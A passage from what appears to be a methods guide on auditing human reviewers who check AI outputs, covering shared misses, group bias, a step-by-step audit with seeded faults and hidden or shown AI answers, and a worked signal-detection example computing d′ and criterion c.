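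Both reviewers may miss the same fault because some faults are hard for everyone. In the hate-speech study, the posts that people disagreed about also tended to be those on which they contradicted themselves (a correlation of 0.62), which suggests that difficulty depends partly on the post. To test whether a bad precedent also contributes, the team can show the precedent to only one reviewer in each pair. If the two reviewers then miss the same fault less often, the precedent was causing some of these shared misses.

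Whole groups can share a bias too. Li and colleagues found that the average scores of 12 graduate students were very reliable, as were those of six language models, but the two sets of averages agreed less well with each other. At least one group must have shared habits that adding more members of the same group would not have averaged out. A panel that settles an organisation's seeded cases should therefore include somebody from outside the team that trained the reviewers.

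### An audit in order

The audit below suits a team of about ten reviewers. Before it starts, a panel that can't see the AI's answers should agree on the correct decision for each seeded case and set aside any case it can't settle.

1. Hide the AI's answer on a random sample of ordinary cases. Reviewers decide these unaided, and the tool records their decisions. Two reviewers should decide some of the cases separately, to show how far they agree when neither has seen the AI's answer.
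2. Repeat some of those cases about two months later, with the AI's answer still hidden. If it were visible the second time, a changed decision could be due to the AI. Leave out cases affected by a policy change, add new cases to estimate how many reviewers remember, and report percent agreement, kappa and the corrected figure.
3. Seed faulty and sound outputs, both among the cases with the AI's answer hidden and in the ordinary queue. This can go on during the two-month break. Give some of the seeded faults to two reviewers and count the double misses.
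4. Vary the precedents in a training queue, as in the test of flipped decisions described earlier. Assign reviewers at random to see each seeded case once, with no precedents, correct ones or misleading ones.
5. Compute discrimination (d′) and the criterion (c) for each condition.

Each reviewer should contribute equally to every condition, and half should start with the AI's answer hidden and half with it shown. Haygood and colleagues found that 15 of 68 experiments had shown at least one condition in the same order to every reader, so practice or memory could have favoured whichever condition came later.

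Suppose the team gets these results from 100 faulty and 100 sound outputs in each condition.

| Condition | Faulty outputs rejected | Sound outputs rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer hidden, no precedents | 75% | 10% | 1.96 | 0.30 |
| AI's answer shown, no precedents | 62% | 5% | 1.95 | 0.67 |
| AI's answer shown, correct precedents | 80% | 5% | 2.49 | 0.40 |
| AI's answer shown, misleading precedents | 50% | 12% | 1.17 | 0.59 |

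Showing the AI's answer made the reviewers more lenient but no worse at telling faulty outputs from sound ones. If missed faults have serious consequences, the team could ask for stricter decisions or hide the answer on risky cases. Misleading precedents are a bigger problem because they lowered the reviewers' ability to tell faulty outputs from sound ones (d′) by 0.78, and no change in strictness can make up for that.

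With these numbers, the rise in leniency and the harm from misleading precedents are both larger than chance would normally produce, but the benefit of correct precedents, a gain of 0.54 in d′, is not. These conclusions are slightly less certain than they appear, because they treat the 200 decisions in each condition as independent although the same ten people made them.

The audit requires 800 decisions, or 80 per reviewer, before any repeats. Each reviewer sees only ten seeded faults per condition, which is too few to rank individual reviewers. A smaller team could drop the condition with correct precedents and put the effort into the other three. It could no longer show that its case store helps, but it could still test whether a bad entry can mislead its reviewers.
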